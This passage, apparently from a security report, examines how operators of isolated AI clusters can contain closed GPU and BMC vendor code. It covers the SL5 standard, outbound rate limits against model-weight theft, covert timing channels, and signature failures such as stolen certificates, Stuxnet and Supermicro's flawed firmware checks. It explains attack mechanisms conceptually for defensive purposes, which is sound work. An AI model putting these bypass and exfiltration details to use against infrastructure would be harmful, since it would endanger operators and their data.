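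The open modules became the default two years later. Armstrong (2024), in *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules*, announced the change for release R560 and reported equal or better application performance. Confidential computing already required the open modules, as did the new Grace Hopper and Blackwell platforms. Cost was part of the reason for the change. An NVIDIA employee wrote in the forum thread *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary* that the company had been running its test plans on closed modules, closed modules with the GSP, and open modules. Testing all three was expensive, so NVIDIA concentrated on the open modules and steered users towards them.

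Linux distributions followed. With driver 590, Arch Linux replaced the closed modules in its main packages with the open ones (*NVIDIA 590 driver drops Pascal and lower support*). NVIDIA then stopped providing the closed modules as packages for Debian and Red Hat systems with driver 615, released on 9 September 2026 (UbuntuHandbook, *NVIDIA 615.71.09 Released with Better Windows Gaming on Linux*, 2026). One user noticed that a package had shrunk from 89 MB to 12 KB, and another asked whether they had missed an announcement. A reply on NVIDIA's forum confirmed the change, but users pointed out that the driver's documentation still listed both versions.

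The latest release, 615.78.08, followed on 7 October. Linuxiac's *NVIDIA 615.78.08 Linux Driver Brings Vulkan Latency, Wayland Fixes* (2026) lists graphics improvements and a change to how the main kernel module handles suspend, but no newly opened component. In more than four years, NVIDIA has extended its open kernel modules to more GPUs and made them harder to avoid, but it has not opened the rest of the driver.

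NVIDIA's open kernel modules have never supported the Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations, so owners of this older hardware have gained nothing from their release. NVIDIA has also made 580 the last driver series for these generations. An isolated cluster of V100s, which are Volta cards, therefore stays on NVIDIA's closed kernel modules.

### Why the GSP made it possible

Turing is the cut-off because it was the first generation with a GSP. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the open modules depend on the GSP. In its 2022 announcement, NVIDIA also credited the GSP, which it had introduced in stages over the previous year, with making the release possible.

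The GSP firmware now does much of the work of initializing and managing the GPU, so readers of the kernel module can see the requests it sends but not how the GPU carries them out. Without the GSP, publishing the module would have meant publishing the code for that work, along with whatever it revealed about the hardware.

cypherpunks2 (2025), in *Open Source?*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, draws a blunt conclusion: NVIDIA could open its driver without revealing anything new about how its GPUs work. The commenter is anonymous, but the account fits NVIDIA's own. It may be slightly unfair to the open modules, which still contain code for memory management, fault handling and confidential computing that security researchers have used to study the closed parts.

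NVIDIA's comparison of the two versions shows that the closed modules can run with the GSP switched off on some GPUs, whereas the open modules always need its firmware. An operator who prefers open modules therefore has to accept a large closed program on the GPU. This isn't necessarily a bad exchange, because code moved to the GSP no longer has the full privileges of the server's kernel, so a mistake in it is less likely to bring down the operating system or expose all of its memory. However, operators could at least observe the code with ordinary Linux debugging tools when it ran in the kernel, and those tools do not reach inside the GSP.

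### What remains closed

Besides the kernel modules, NVIDIA publishes the source of NCCL, the library that exchanges results between GPUs during training, and of CUTLASS, a collection of building blocks for fast matrix multiplication. It also publishes some hardware documentation. The GPU's firmware, the user-space driver, the assembler and the most heavily used CUDA libraries remain closed.

NVIDIA's published source includes small firmware programs that help start the GPU, stored as long arrays of numbers in C files. These files compile like any others, but no programmer can read the arrays as code. An operator who compiles every file therefore still ends up with a module that contains closed binaries.

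NVIDIA has given little reason to expect it to open more of its code. It said in its 2022 announcement that user-space components such as CUDA would remain closed. When a user asked in the 2024 forum thread about R560 whether NVIDIA would open more of the user-space driver, the employee was "not aware of any plans" to publish other parts of the driver stack. One employee's answer is not a promise about the future, but no later release has contradicted it.

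### What an isolated operator gains

Being able to rebuild the modules is probably the most useful gain. A kernel module has to fit the exact Linux kernel that loads it, and isolated sites often use kernels they have hardened or stripped down. NVIDIA's closed modules also came with a thin layer of source that operators could compile to fit their kernel, but the core was closed. With the open modules, an operator can also change the core, such as when a new kernel breaks it. The operator can then sign the rebuilt modules with its own key and set the kernel to load only modules signed with that key. It doesn't need to prove that NVIDIA's compiled copy matches the source, since the cluster never runs that copy.

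Updates also become easier to examine. Debian has published a line-by-line comparison of the open modules in releases 535.247.01 and 535.261.03, and an isolated operator can produce the same kind of comparison at the transfer point. Comparing two releases of the GSP firmware shows only which bytes differ. The source comparison will be long, though. NVIDIA generates each published snapshot from an internal codebase that it shares across operating systems, and warns that outside contributions may not appear as separate changes. A three-line security fix could be hard to find among thousands of unrelated edits.

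Operators who find the fix can apply it to the version they already run. Otherwise they would have to replace the whole driver, because the modules work only with firmware and user-space components from the same release. Operators can also add their own logging. NVIDIA suggested in its announcement that they could trace how the kernel schedules a workload, and Gu and colleagues intercepted the GSP's messages where the open driver sends them.

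None of this opens the firmware on the other side of the message queue. When a GSP request times out, as in the University of Illinois logs, an operator can now read the code that sent the request and add logging to record what the GPU was doing, but still cannot see why no reply came. Once NVIDIA stops supporting a GPU, the operator can extend its life only by keeping the old closed components and repairing the kernel module to work with them.

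### Other drivers for the same GPUs

An operator who wants more readable code could consider nouveau, a driver in the main Linux kernel that volunteers started in the mid-2000s by reverse-engineering NVIDIA's cards. From 2014 NVIDIA's new GPUs required signed firmware for some functions, and nouveau could not run many of them at full speed. In its 2022 announcement NVIDIA said nouveau could use the same GSP firmware as the official driver to control clock speeds and cooling. Linux 6.7, released in January 2024, added this support. But according to the employee in the R560 thread, NVIDIA's closed user-space software does not run on nouveau, so operators cannot use CUDA with it.

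Nova is the planned successor for GPUs with a GSP. Its developers, several of them NVIDIA employees, write it in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The patch *Add initial driver stub* describes it as a base for other drivers, including one for graphics and computing. Linux Plumbers Conference's *Nova Update* (2025) reports that it grew from 286 lines of code in May 2025 to 6,872 that December. By then it could start the GSP on Ampere GPUs and the later Ada generation, but it did not yet support compute or graphics.

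The same month, Hubbard (2025), an NVIDIA engineer, submitted 31 patches to bring Hopper and Blackwell to the same point. With these patches, Nova could receive a message from the GSP firmware on these GPUs and print the product's name, though Hubbard had tested this on only one Blackwell card. Ježek reports in *Ovladač Nvidia Nova s novinkami pro jádro Linux 7.3* that by August 2026 the work for Linux 7.3 included a better start-up process and more support for Hopper and Blackwell. Ježek also cites a report by the Linux news site Phoronix that many people at NVIDIA now work on Nova.

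Nova's development depends on NVIDIA's firmware. Courbot, another NVIDIA engineer, explained that Nova began with firmware version 570.144 and would later drop it for a version that NVIDIA is designing with the main Linux kernel in mind. According to a reply on the kernel mailing list, the project cannot rely on NVIDIA for a stable firmware interface, which was one reason for giving up on nouveau. At the end of 2025, NVIDIA engineers led sessions on the firmware's future and on CUDA at the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Nova GPU Workshop* (2025). A more stable interface would help outsiders write drivers, but it would not let them read the firmware.

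nvdriver takes the opposite approach to nouveau. It replaces the kernel module and keeps NVIDIA's user-space driver, so existing CUDA programs can run. It also keeps NVIDIA's firmware. Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (2026) lists nine supported generations, from Maxwell to Rubin. Bartlett found that for everything except the V100, QuixiAI had checked the code only in an emulator, although one outside contributor had run CUDA on an RTX 3090. WinFuture's *Nachgebauter Nvidia-Treiber umgeht GPU-Sperren, steigert Performance* (2026) also describes a project at an early stage. It is nowhere near fit for a production cluster, but it gives V100 owners something NVIDIA never did, a kernel driver they can read.

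AMD, NVIDIA's main competitor in AI accelerators, has opened much more of its software. Its kernel driver is part of Linux, and most of ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA, is open source, including the compiler, the runtime and the libraries for matrix multiplication and neural networks. An operator can trace a multiplication from PyTorch to the command the GPU receives. AMD's compiler builds on LLVM, an open-source project with many contributors, so it at least allows the checks that are impossible with ptxas, NVIDIA's closed assembler. But AMD's GPUs also load closed, signed firmware for scheduling, power management and security.

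| Driver | Kernel part | User-space part | GPU firmware | Runs CUDA programs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's open modules | Open, separate from the main Linux kernel | Closed | NVIDIA's, closed | Yes |
| nouveau | Open, in Linux | Open, mainly for graphics | NVIDIA's, closed | No |
| Nova | Open, in Linux, unfinished | Still to come in December 2025 | NVIDIA's, closed | No |
| nvdriver | Open, experimental | NVIDIA's, closed | NVIDIA's, closed | Yes, mostly tested on the V100 |
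| AMD's ROCm | Open, in Linux | Mostly open | AMD's, closed | Only after conversion to AMD's platform |

An operator can therefore estimate what readable code would require. Moving to AMD would make most of the code on the server readable, but the operator would have to convert software written for CUDA, retest it, and give up libraries that have no good equivalent. No purchase on this list makes the GPU's firmware readable, so an operator who insists on reading it would need a special arrangement with the vendor.

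### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

Britain tried such an arrangement with Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer of telecoms equipment. In 2010 the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned and funded the centre. The centre's staff held British security clearances and could read the source code of products that British phone companies used. In 2014 the government added an oversight board, which published a report every year and was later chaired by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security.

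Its 2018 report found that the board could give only "limited assurance" that the country had dealt with the risks. One of the main reasons was the lack of proven binary equivalence. Nobody could show from end to end that the phone companies' binaries had been built from the source code the inspectors had, so a flaw the inspectors ruled out in the source might still have been present in the network.

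The 2019 report traced much of the trouble to the way Huawei built its software. The company had poor control over which versions of components went into a product, and some of its outdated tools did not give the same output each time. Such problems can arise without bad intent. It is hard to make a build process repeatable if it wasn't designed that way, particularly for a large family of products with many versions. The board saw no material progress on the problems it had raised a year earlier.

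Reading the source still showed that Huawei's own code was poor. In one version of the software for a 4G base station, the inspectors counted 70 full copies of OpenSSL, an encryption library, in four different versions. They also found that more than 600 direct calls to memory-copying functions, about 11% of the total, used unsafe functions even though the developers had safe alternatives. Careless memory copying is a common cause of exploitable flaws. The NCSC did not believe that the defects came from interference by the Chinese state.

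However, the inspectors could not repair the defects they found, so they reported them to Huawei and the phone companies and waited. The 2020 report described serious vulnerabilities in fixed-line network equipment, again caused by poor code, and recorded only limited progress by Huawei. The board once more offered limited assurance.

The centre had government backing, a vendor that wanted access to the British market, and years to learn the products. Few cluster operators could match those advantages. A bank that obtained NVIDIA's firmware source under a confidentiality agreement would meet the same obstacle sooner. Because of the signature and any encryption, the bank could not just compile the source and compare the result with NVIDIA's file. NVIDIA would also have to supply the exact build tools and an unencrypted copy of the image, or a way to separate the code from its signature. The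 bank would then have to repeat the comparison for every driver release.

The British government acted before the centre had finished its work. In January 2020 it decided to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of the phone networks and cap its share of the rest at 35%. In July it banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered the removal of existing Huawei equipment from the 5G networks by 2027. Its stated reason was new American sanctions, rather than a discovery in the source code. The sanctions would force Huawei to change how it designed and manufactured its chips, and the NCSC no longer felt able to vouch for the resulting products.

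## The case for containing vendor code as if it were hostile

Britain restricted where Huawei equipment could go in its phone networks without first settling whether the company's code was safe. People who favour containment would treat the closed code in an AI cluster the same way. An operator can't learn everything an update does from its signature or source code before deciding whether to install it, but can limit beforehand how much damage the update could do.

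*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, recommends zero trust, a milder version of this idea. Zero trust assumes that attackers will get in somewhere, so every user, device and program has to prove its right to each thing it requests. The draft pairs this with hardware roots of trust and confidential computing, so it does not treat containment as a replacement for the vendor's signatures.

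### The SL5 standard

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which the SL5 Task Force published in May, applies containment to a whole data centre. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, defined in 2024 for protecting a model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The adversary at this level is one of the world's most capable state institutions, working on a top-priority operation with techniques years ahead of anything published. Such an adversary might well get inside a chip supplier, so the supplier's honesty would not be enough.

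According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people from AI companies, data centre operators, chip suppliers and national security take part in the Task Force, and current best practice at the leading AI companies does not reach Security Level 5 (SL5). The SL5 standard is voluntary and at version 0.1. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that SL5 remains possible by 2028 or 2029. NIST (2026) put it on the agenda of a July workshop alongside a RAND standard for the less demanding SL3. The Task Force planned to build a prototype data centre with AI companies during 2026, according to MATS, a research training programme.

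Under the standard, a company does its most sensitive AI work on a network with no outside connections. That network contains Weight Enclaves, smaller isolated networks for the weights and the machines that work on them directly. Each enclave occupies a single site and has no network link to any other enclave. Approved code, requests and model outputs cross its boundary through controlled interfaces.

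Nothing runs in an enclave unless it is on an approved list. Staff test and sign each program before it goes in, and they cannot write and run code interactively there. Researchers who want to try something quickly do so outside the enclave, on confined machines with limited privileges. These rules would stop a malicious package that arrives with a training job. They protect less against NVIDIA's user-space driver, because the GPUs need it to work and the operator can fix which version runs but not what it does.

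The standard also sets demanding rules for the accelerators in an enclave. They must keep the server out of the memory that holds sensitive data, even if an intruder has full administrator rights on the server. They must also encrypt what they send one another and check a signature on every program they run, down to individual mathematical routines. An intruder could still leak data by combining approved routines in a particular order. The Task Force suggests that firmware could enforce an approved order, but it lists as open questions whether this is feasible for ordinary training and inference and whether accelerators that meet the requirements will be available in time.

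Most of these rules protect the accelerator from a hostile server and offer much less protection from a hostile accelerator. The standard requires accelerators to accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, because firmware implements all the other protections. Operators also test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the server cannot read protected memory, that attestation works, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. A GPU could pass all three tests while running firmware with a backdoor, if its manufacturer had signed that firmware. The most ambitious containment plan therefore relies on the vendor's signature for the component that handles the weights, and any mechanism for containing the GPU's firmware has to sit outside the GPU.

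### Limiting what can leave

The strongest such measure in the standard is a limit, enforced by separate hardware, on how fast data can leave an enclave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) states the principle that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they use. The operator doesn't have to detect the theft or know which component is hostile.

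Suppose a model's weights take up 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, and the enclave's outbound limit is 1 megabit per second, or 10⁶ bits per second. Sending the weights takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 93 days.

A single 400-gigabit network card, a common type in AI servers, could send the same file in 20 seconds. Yet 1 megabit per second is enough for roughly 20,000 English words a second, which would serve many people reading a model's answers. These figures are illustrative. The Task Force leaves the actual limit to be set according to the size of the model and the threat.

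The 93 days depend on several assumptions, including that the thief sends the weights at full size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that attackers could compress weights 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality, which would reduce the 93 days to between one and six. The operator should therefore base the limit on the smallest useful version of the model.

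Another stated assumption of the standard is that the model is much larger than the outputs people need from it. This holds for text but might not for a company that generates video. If outputs are too large, the operator can reduce them inside the enclave before sending them, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning and keeping only the answer. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* adds that text generally compresses better than weights, so an operator who compresses outputs can tighten the limit without cutting off any users. In the strictest arrangement it describes, the most capable model sends only very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which writes the full text for the user.

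The limit also has to cover every route by which data can leave. The standard bans wireless devices, and racks in an enclave need shielding because hostile code might send signals by varying the hardware's electromagnetic emissions. In an ordinary isolated cluster, the main route is a disk that someone carries out, and one disk can hold the whole model. The operator would have to count the bytes written to all outgoing disks, including failed drives returned to the manufacturer.

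Finally, a rate limit only delays theft. At 1 megabit per second, almost 4 terabytes could leave in a year, or nearly four copies of the example model. The operator also needs to notice the theft, replace the model or limit the total amount of data sent. A rate limit does little to protect small secrets. Ten million customer records of 100 bytes each total 1 gigabyte, which would leave in a little over two hours. A bank that isolates its cluster mainly to protect customer data would therefore benefit much less than an AI company protecting a large model.

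For inbound traffic, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data diodes, which physically restrict data to one direction, so an update could enter without opening a path back out. RAND considers such a data centre buildable today with proven technology. That sounds more optimistic than the Task Force, which had doubts about accelerators, but RAND's design is for running finished models and requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

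### Containing one component at a time

Operators who will never build to SL5 can still use ordinary tools to restrict what each component can reach. The baseboard management controller (BMC) is the obvious place to start, since it can reflash and restart its server. NVIDIA recommends putting BMCs on a separate management network, but if they can reach one another there, one compromised BMC can attack the rest. The switches should let each BMC communicate only with the management station, and administrators should have to go through that station to reach the BMCs.

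This keeps a compromised BMC from spreading the compromise to other machines, but the BMC still has full control of its own server. On many boards the host can also update the BMC's firmware, through a path inside the server that doesn't pass through the switches. An intruder who controls the host's operating system might get into the BMC that way, and from there onto the management network.

For devices inside the server, the main tool is the input–output memory management unit (IOMMU), a circuit in the CPU that controls devices' access to the host's memory. The operating system keeps a table for each device, or group of devices, listing the memory it may use. When a GPU or NIC tries to read or write an address, the IOMMU looks up the address in that table, translates it into a physical location and lets the request through. If the table has no entry for the address, the IOMMU blocks the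 request and reports a fault. Without this check, a device with direct memory access could read the operating system's memory.

The IOMMU allows whatever memory accesses its tables permit, and the GPU's kernel module requests the entries the GPU needs from the operating system. This is a good reason to prefer NVIDIA's open modules, since the operator can read the code that makes those requests. Direct traffic between GPUs and network cards is harder to control because it can pass through a switch on the server board without reaching the IOMMU. Sending that traffic to the CPU for checking slows it down, so operators of training clusters often turn the checking off.

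Paths between servers present a similar trade-off. An operator can configure the switches so that the servers in one training job can reach each other and their storage, but not servers running other jobs. Servers within a job exchange so much data that the operator can block little of the traffic between them. Inspecting that traffic is also hard. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, monitoring that works on office networks may be infeasible at the speeds AI requires. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, proposes adding taps to the links between untrusted servers. The taps would have to catch almost all communication, and the operator would have to trust them.

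*IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft Research, MIT and Princeton, went further and put the boundary around the whole server. It argues that the software for large AI jobs has become too complex for users to have any basis for trusting it. The server's only network device is an NVIDIA BlueField card, which ignores administrative commands from the server. A cable connects the card to the server's BMC, so the card can restart and reinstall the server.

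Even if all traffic is encrypted, hostile software could send a message by speeding up and slowing down legitimate traffic. In an ordinary setup, a program that overloaded the server's memory raised the average network delay by 44%, which anyone watching the wire could detect. IOValve's card sends encrypted packets of equal size at fixed intervals and fills the gaps with dummy data. With the same program running, the delay rose only from 7.04 to 7.09 microseconds.

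Fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 models took 2.1% to 4.1% longer under IOValve. This is encouraging, but the test used two servers with one old GPU each and no direct path between GPU and network card. When Lee and colleagues measured large data exchanges separately from training, throughput fell by roughly 19% to 39%, so a big training run that spends more time on the network would probably slow down more. The card IOValve uses is also made by NVIDIA, so an operator who suspects NVIDIA would be relying on one of its devices to contain another. AMD and Intel make similar cards, and the design could in principle be moved to one of them.

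### Weights in the clear

None of these tools can hide the weights from the GPU. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* explains that even in confidential mode, the GPU decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory. The GPU's cores can't use the weights while they are encrypted. The GPU's firmware manages that memory, and an IOMMU cannot help because the GPU received the weights legitimately. Hostile firmware would still need to get them out of the enclave, but in many clusters NVIDIA supplies the firmware for both the GPU and the network card. A single compromised supplier could then control the whole path from the GPU's memory to the enclave's outbound limit.

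NVIDIA's current products also fall short of the separation that the SL5 standard requires. In a whitepaper on protecting models during inference, Anthropic and the security company Irregular distinguish accelerators that have their own protected environment from designs that extend a CPU's enclave to the accelerator. The standard states that isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depends on the CPU. An operator who uses Blackwell's own protections to contain GPU code must therefore also trust Intel or AMD, despite the memory-bus attacks of 2025.

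### Sabotage and shutdown

Containment is weakest against code that can do harm without sending anything out. Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that SL5 was meant to protect against malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft. The first version of the standard does far more about theft than about the other two, and IOValve excludes sabotage.

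In the simplest case, the firmware stops the GPU on a set date. It needs no command from outside to do this, and an outbound limit would have no effect on it. The operator could give the servers a false date, but the firmware might count hours of use instead. Saving copies of a training run on storage that the GPUs cannot overwrite would preserve the work up to the shutdown, but would not restore the GPUs.

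A GPU could return slightly wrong results that are hard to notice but make a model worse, or make it misbehave on certain inputs. Defective chips already do something similar by accident. Guo and Tomlinson call this silent data corruption, and report that many defective chips pass manufacturers' tests. Google deals with it through software checks, hardware screening and redundancy. An operator who repeats a random sample of calculations to catch these accidental errors would also catch some deliberate corruption. But identical GPUs running identical firmware could give the same wrong answer twice.

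### Buying from two suppliers

The usual remedy for a fault shared by identical devices is to buy different ones. The SL5 standard requires this for network encryptors, which encrypt all traffic between two sites. Each link needs at least two encryptors in series, from different manufacturers, following the NSA's "Rule of Two." If one has a flaw or a backdoor, the other's encryption still protects the traffic.

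The rule is hard to extend to GPUs. Suppose each supplier's product has a probability *p* of containing a backdoor, independently of the other's. An attacker needs a backdoor in both encryptors, which has probability *p*². If GPUs from two suppliers each hold the full weights, a backdoor in either is enough, and the probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)², or nearly 2*p* when *p* is small. With *p* at 5%, the risk is 0.25% for the pair of encryptors and 9.75% for the mixed GPUs, compared with 5% for GPUs from one supplier. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) likewise argues that when AI companies spread their models over chips from several makers, the weights are only as secure as the least secure chip.

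A second GPU supplier is much more useful against sabotage and shutdown. If NVIDIA's GPUs all stopped on the same day, AMD's would probably keep working. The operator could also repeat a sample of NVIDIA's calculations on AMD's hardware. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* includes a similar plan for verifying an untrusted data centre's computations. It combines random samples from records that the data centre has committed to in advance with repeated computation on several different trusted systems. But NVIDIA's and AMD's chips often round numbers differently, so the operator would have to accept small discrepancies, and a careful saboteur could stay within them.

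The standard calls for a diverse supply of critical components only "where feasible," and for compensating measures otherwise. For GPUs, the main obstacle is the cost of moving away from CUDA. Using two brands also doesn't guarantee full independence, because they may share a chip factory, memory supplier or BMC firmware. For an operator that can't afford to duplicate the whole cluster, a reasonable compromise might be a small reserve of AMD servers, enough to check samples and keep essential services running.

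### Designing the chip in-house

A few companies can avoid the GPU vendor by designing their own accelerators. Google (TPUs) and Amazon (Trainium) already do, and Guo and Tomlinson note that more model developers and inference providers are now developing custom chips. Such a company can write the firmware, read all of it, build it from source and sign it with its own key. It can also include the protections that SL5 requires, which have to be in the design before manufacturing starts.

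A company that designs its own chips still has to trust whoever makes them. OpenAI's custom chips, for example, involve Broadcom, and most designers rely on outside factories, purchased circuit designs and specialist design software. The Task Force warns that an attacker who can alter a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. The US government has a programme of trusted chip factories, but private companies generally cannot use it unless they are working on a government contract. The company also has to protect its own signing key, since an employee who stole it could sign firmware for every accelerator in the cluster.

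The BMCs, drives and network cards would usually still come from other suppliers, with those suppliers' firmware. Very few operators of isolated clusters could afford to design a chip. If a bank obtained its accelerators from Google or Amazon, it would have to contain that company's firmware instead of NVIDIA's.

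## Does a valid signature show that an update is safe?

A valid signature shows only that someone with the private key approved the update, not that the update is safe. Yet an operator who isolates vendor code still relies on signatures to decide what gets in. The SL5 standard, for example, lets an accelerator run any firmware that its manufacturer has signed. An unsafe update can pass if the key has been stolen, the signature-checking code is faulty, the update is an old version with known flaws, or the vendor signed something harmful. All four have happened, and isolation would have helped much more with some than with others.

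### Stolen keys

In February 2022 the criminal group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA's network and took what it said was a terabyte of data. According to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022), the group threatened to publish everything unless NVIDIA made its GPU drivers open source on all operating systems by 4 March. NVIDIA published its Linux kernel modules that May, but the threat was probably not the reason, because the company had already spent a year introducing the GSP that made publication possible.

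The leak included two code-signing certificates and the means to sign new files with them. INCIBE's *NVIDIA suffers cybersecurity incident* (2022) records that NVIDIA reported their theft. One certificate was valid from 2011 to 2014 and the other from 2015 to 2018. Both had expired, but ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022) reports that malware signed with them appeared within a day of the leak. The malware included Mimikatz, a tool that extracts passwords from memory, and programs that let an attacker control a computer remotely.

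Windows accepted these files because Microsoft had made an exception for old hardware. A driver signed with an expired certificate normally needs a timestamp showing that it was signed while the certificate was valid. Windows waived this rule for certificates issued before 29 July 2015, and the newer of NVIDIA's two certificates was issued two days before that date. All the malware seen at first used the older one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*. Microsoft could have blocked both certificates, but doing so might have disabled genuine NVIDIA drivers on older machines.

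Other attackers used the same exception. Cisco's security research group, Talos, reported in July 2023 that attackers had deployed thousands of malicious drivers this way, and that certificates stolen from several companies were circulating online. Microsoft blocked the certificates in that report but kept the exception for almost three more years. *Advancing Windows driver security* (Waxman, 2026) announced that from April 2026 Windows would stop trusting this class of driver by default, except for a list of reputable ones. Under the old programme, driver makers had to guard their own private keys, and thieves stole some of those keys. Microsoft now signs new drivers with keys it holds itself.

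The change takes effect slowly on each machine. Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy* explains that Windows enforces the rule only after 250 hours of use and two or three restarts, and resets the count if it finds a driver that would break the rule. The rule comes in a Windows update, so a machine on an isolated network keeps the old exception until staff carry that update in.

The certificates that Lapsus$ stole were for signing Windows software. GPUs check firmware against separate NVIDIA keys, and none of these accounts mentions the theft of one. Most AI clusters run Linux, which checks kernel modules against keys belonging to the distributor or the operator. The stolen certificates were therefore less of a danger to the cluster itself than to nearby Windows computers, such as one that staff use to download and scan updates.

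A stolen firmware key would be much worse. On BlueField cards, for example, fuses store a hash of the key the card accepts, and nobody can restore a blown fuse. The owner might have to replace the card unless the designer had included a spare key and a way to disable the first.

Isolation would have cut off the remote-control programs in the Lapsus$ case, since they need a connection to the attacker. It would not have stopped someone from carrying in a signed file, which is probably how Stuxnet reached its target. Many experts believe Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. The worm, which the security company Symantec analysed in its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), installed Windows drivers with valid signatures, made with keys stolen from the hardware companies Realtek and JMicron.

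The Realtek and JMicron certificates used to sign Stuxnet drivers were still current. JMicron's was valid until July 2012, according to the F-Secure post *Another Signed Stuxnet Binary* (Sean, 2010). The attackers signed a driver with Realtek's key on 25 January 2010, and the certificate authority, VeriSign, did not revoke Realtek's certificate until 16 July. The next day, researchers found a new driver with JMicron's signature, which stayed trusted for another five days. An isolated computer might not have received either revocation. Both companies had offices in the same science park in Taiwan, so analysts at the security companies F-Secure and Symantec wondered whether someone had physically broken in.

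Stuxnet could cross an air gap because it copied itself to removable drives and spread from computer to computer on local networks. Symantec calls its reconstruction of the attack speculation, but these abilities are in the worm's code. Stuxnet searched for computers used to program a particular kind of Siemens industrial controller. Those computers were unlikely to have internet access, so the worm contained everything needed for the sabotage. Its internal timestamps suggest that it infected one target only 12 hours after it was compiled. Malware could enter an isolated cluster in a similar way, on the disks used for updates.

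### A check that trusted the file it was checking

In January 2025, Supermicro, which makes many servers for AI accelerators, disclosed a flaw in how its BMCs checked firmware updates. An attacker could exploit it without stealing a signing key. Alexander Tereshkin found the flaw. He was on the same NVIDIA team that had attacked AMI's BMC firmware. The security firm Binarly then bypassed Supermicro's fixes twice.

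Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, describes three steps in the check:

1. The BMC takes the public key from the firmware it is already running, and the signature from the uploaded image.
2. It reads a table in the uploaded image that lists the signed regions, joins those regions end to end and computes their hash.
3. It checks the signature against the hash and, if they match, allows the update.

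Taking the key from the running firmware is sensible, because an attacker cannot supply a different key with the image. The mistake is in step 2, where the BMC relied on the table before verifying it, so whoever prepared the image could choose which bytes the check covered.

Let *R*₁ to *R*ₙ be the regions in the table. The signature confirms the value of

hash(*R*₁ ‖ *R*₂ ‖ … ‖ *R*ₙ),

where ‖ means that one region follows directly after another. This fixes what the regions contain and their order, but not their positions in the image. The BMC later runs whatever is in the positions from which it normally starts. In a genuine image the BMC runs the same bytes that it checked. In a malicious one, the signature could be valid for Supermicro's code while the BMC ran someone else's. The attacker would not have broken any cryptography.

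Binarly's *Check Your BMC Firmware Twice* (2025) found that the flaws disclosed in January 2025 affected hundreds of Supermicro products. The later flaws came from the same mistake.

| Disclosed | Flaw | Why the check failed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | CVE-2024-10237 | The BMC trusted a table in the uploaded image |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-7937 | The first fix limited what the table could list, but the BMC still accepted a table that an attacker had added |
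| September 2025 | CVE-2025-6198 | Other boards used a separate version of the check with the original mistake |
| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12006 | The fix for CVE-2025-7937 required the table to be in a set place, but did not ensure that the signature covered it |
| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12007 | The fix for CVE-2025-6198 left the same gap |

The first two rounds of fixes added rules about the table's contents or position, apparently in response to the latest demonstration, but left the table unverified. The second round also removed the rules that the first had added on some boards. In the third round, Supermicro addressed the cause. On one group of boards, the BMC now checks that the table it reads is the one the signature covers, so any change to the table changes the hash. On the other group, the new rules ensure that no one can alter the table or any important region without changing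 the hash.

Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, tested both versions and concluded that the flaws had been fixed, after more than a year. Ivanov was concerned, though, that Supermicro was still signing with the same keys, and that on the second group of boards the new checks ran in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an intruder with full control of that system could potentially bypass them. The earlier check had run in a more protected environment.

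An attacker needs administrator access to exploit any of these flaws, either on the BMC or, in some cases, on the server's operating system. This is partly why the 2025 and 2026 flaws are rated 7.2 out of 10 for severity. Supermicro says it knows of no malicious use. An administrator can already do a great deal of damage, but malicious BMC firmware would also survive a password change and a server reinstall, which together normally lock out an intruder with a stolen password.

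Administrator access is also easier to get than it sounds. In August 2026 the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in BMCs from HPE, Dell, Supermicro and others, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. In September, runZero's *Lights Out: The server in your server, exposed and disclosed* (2026) described ways to bypass the login or gain higher privileges on BMCs that use OpenBMC. An attacker could combine such a flaw with a faulty signature check.

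The attacker might not need to log in. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* warns that someone could trick an administrator into installing a malicious image. Isolation would keep a remote attacker away from the BMC, but it would not help if staff carried the image in. Comparing the file's hash with the one Supermicro publishes would help, because that hash covers the whole file, including the table. Staff need to get the hash from Supermicro's website, not from whoever supplied the image.

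### Old versions with valid signatures

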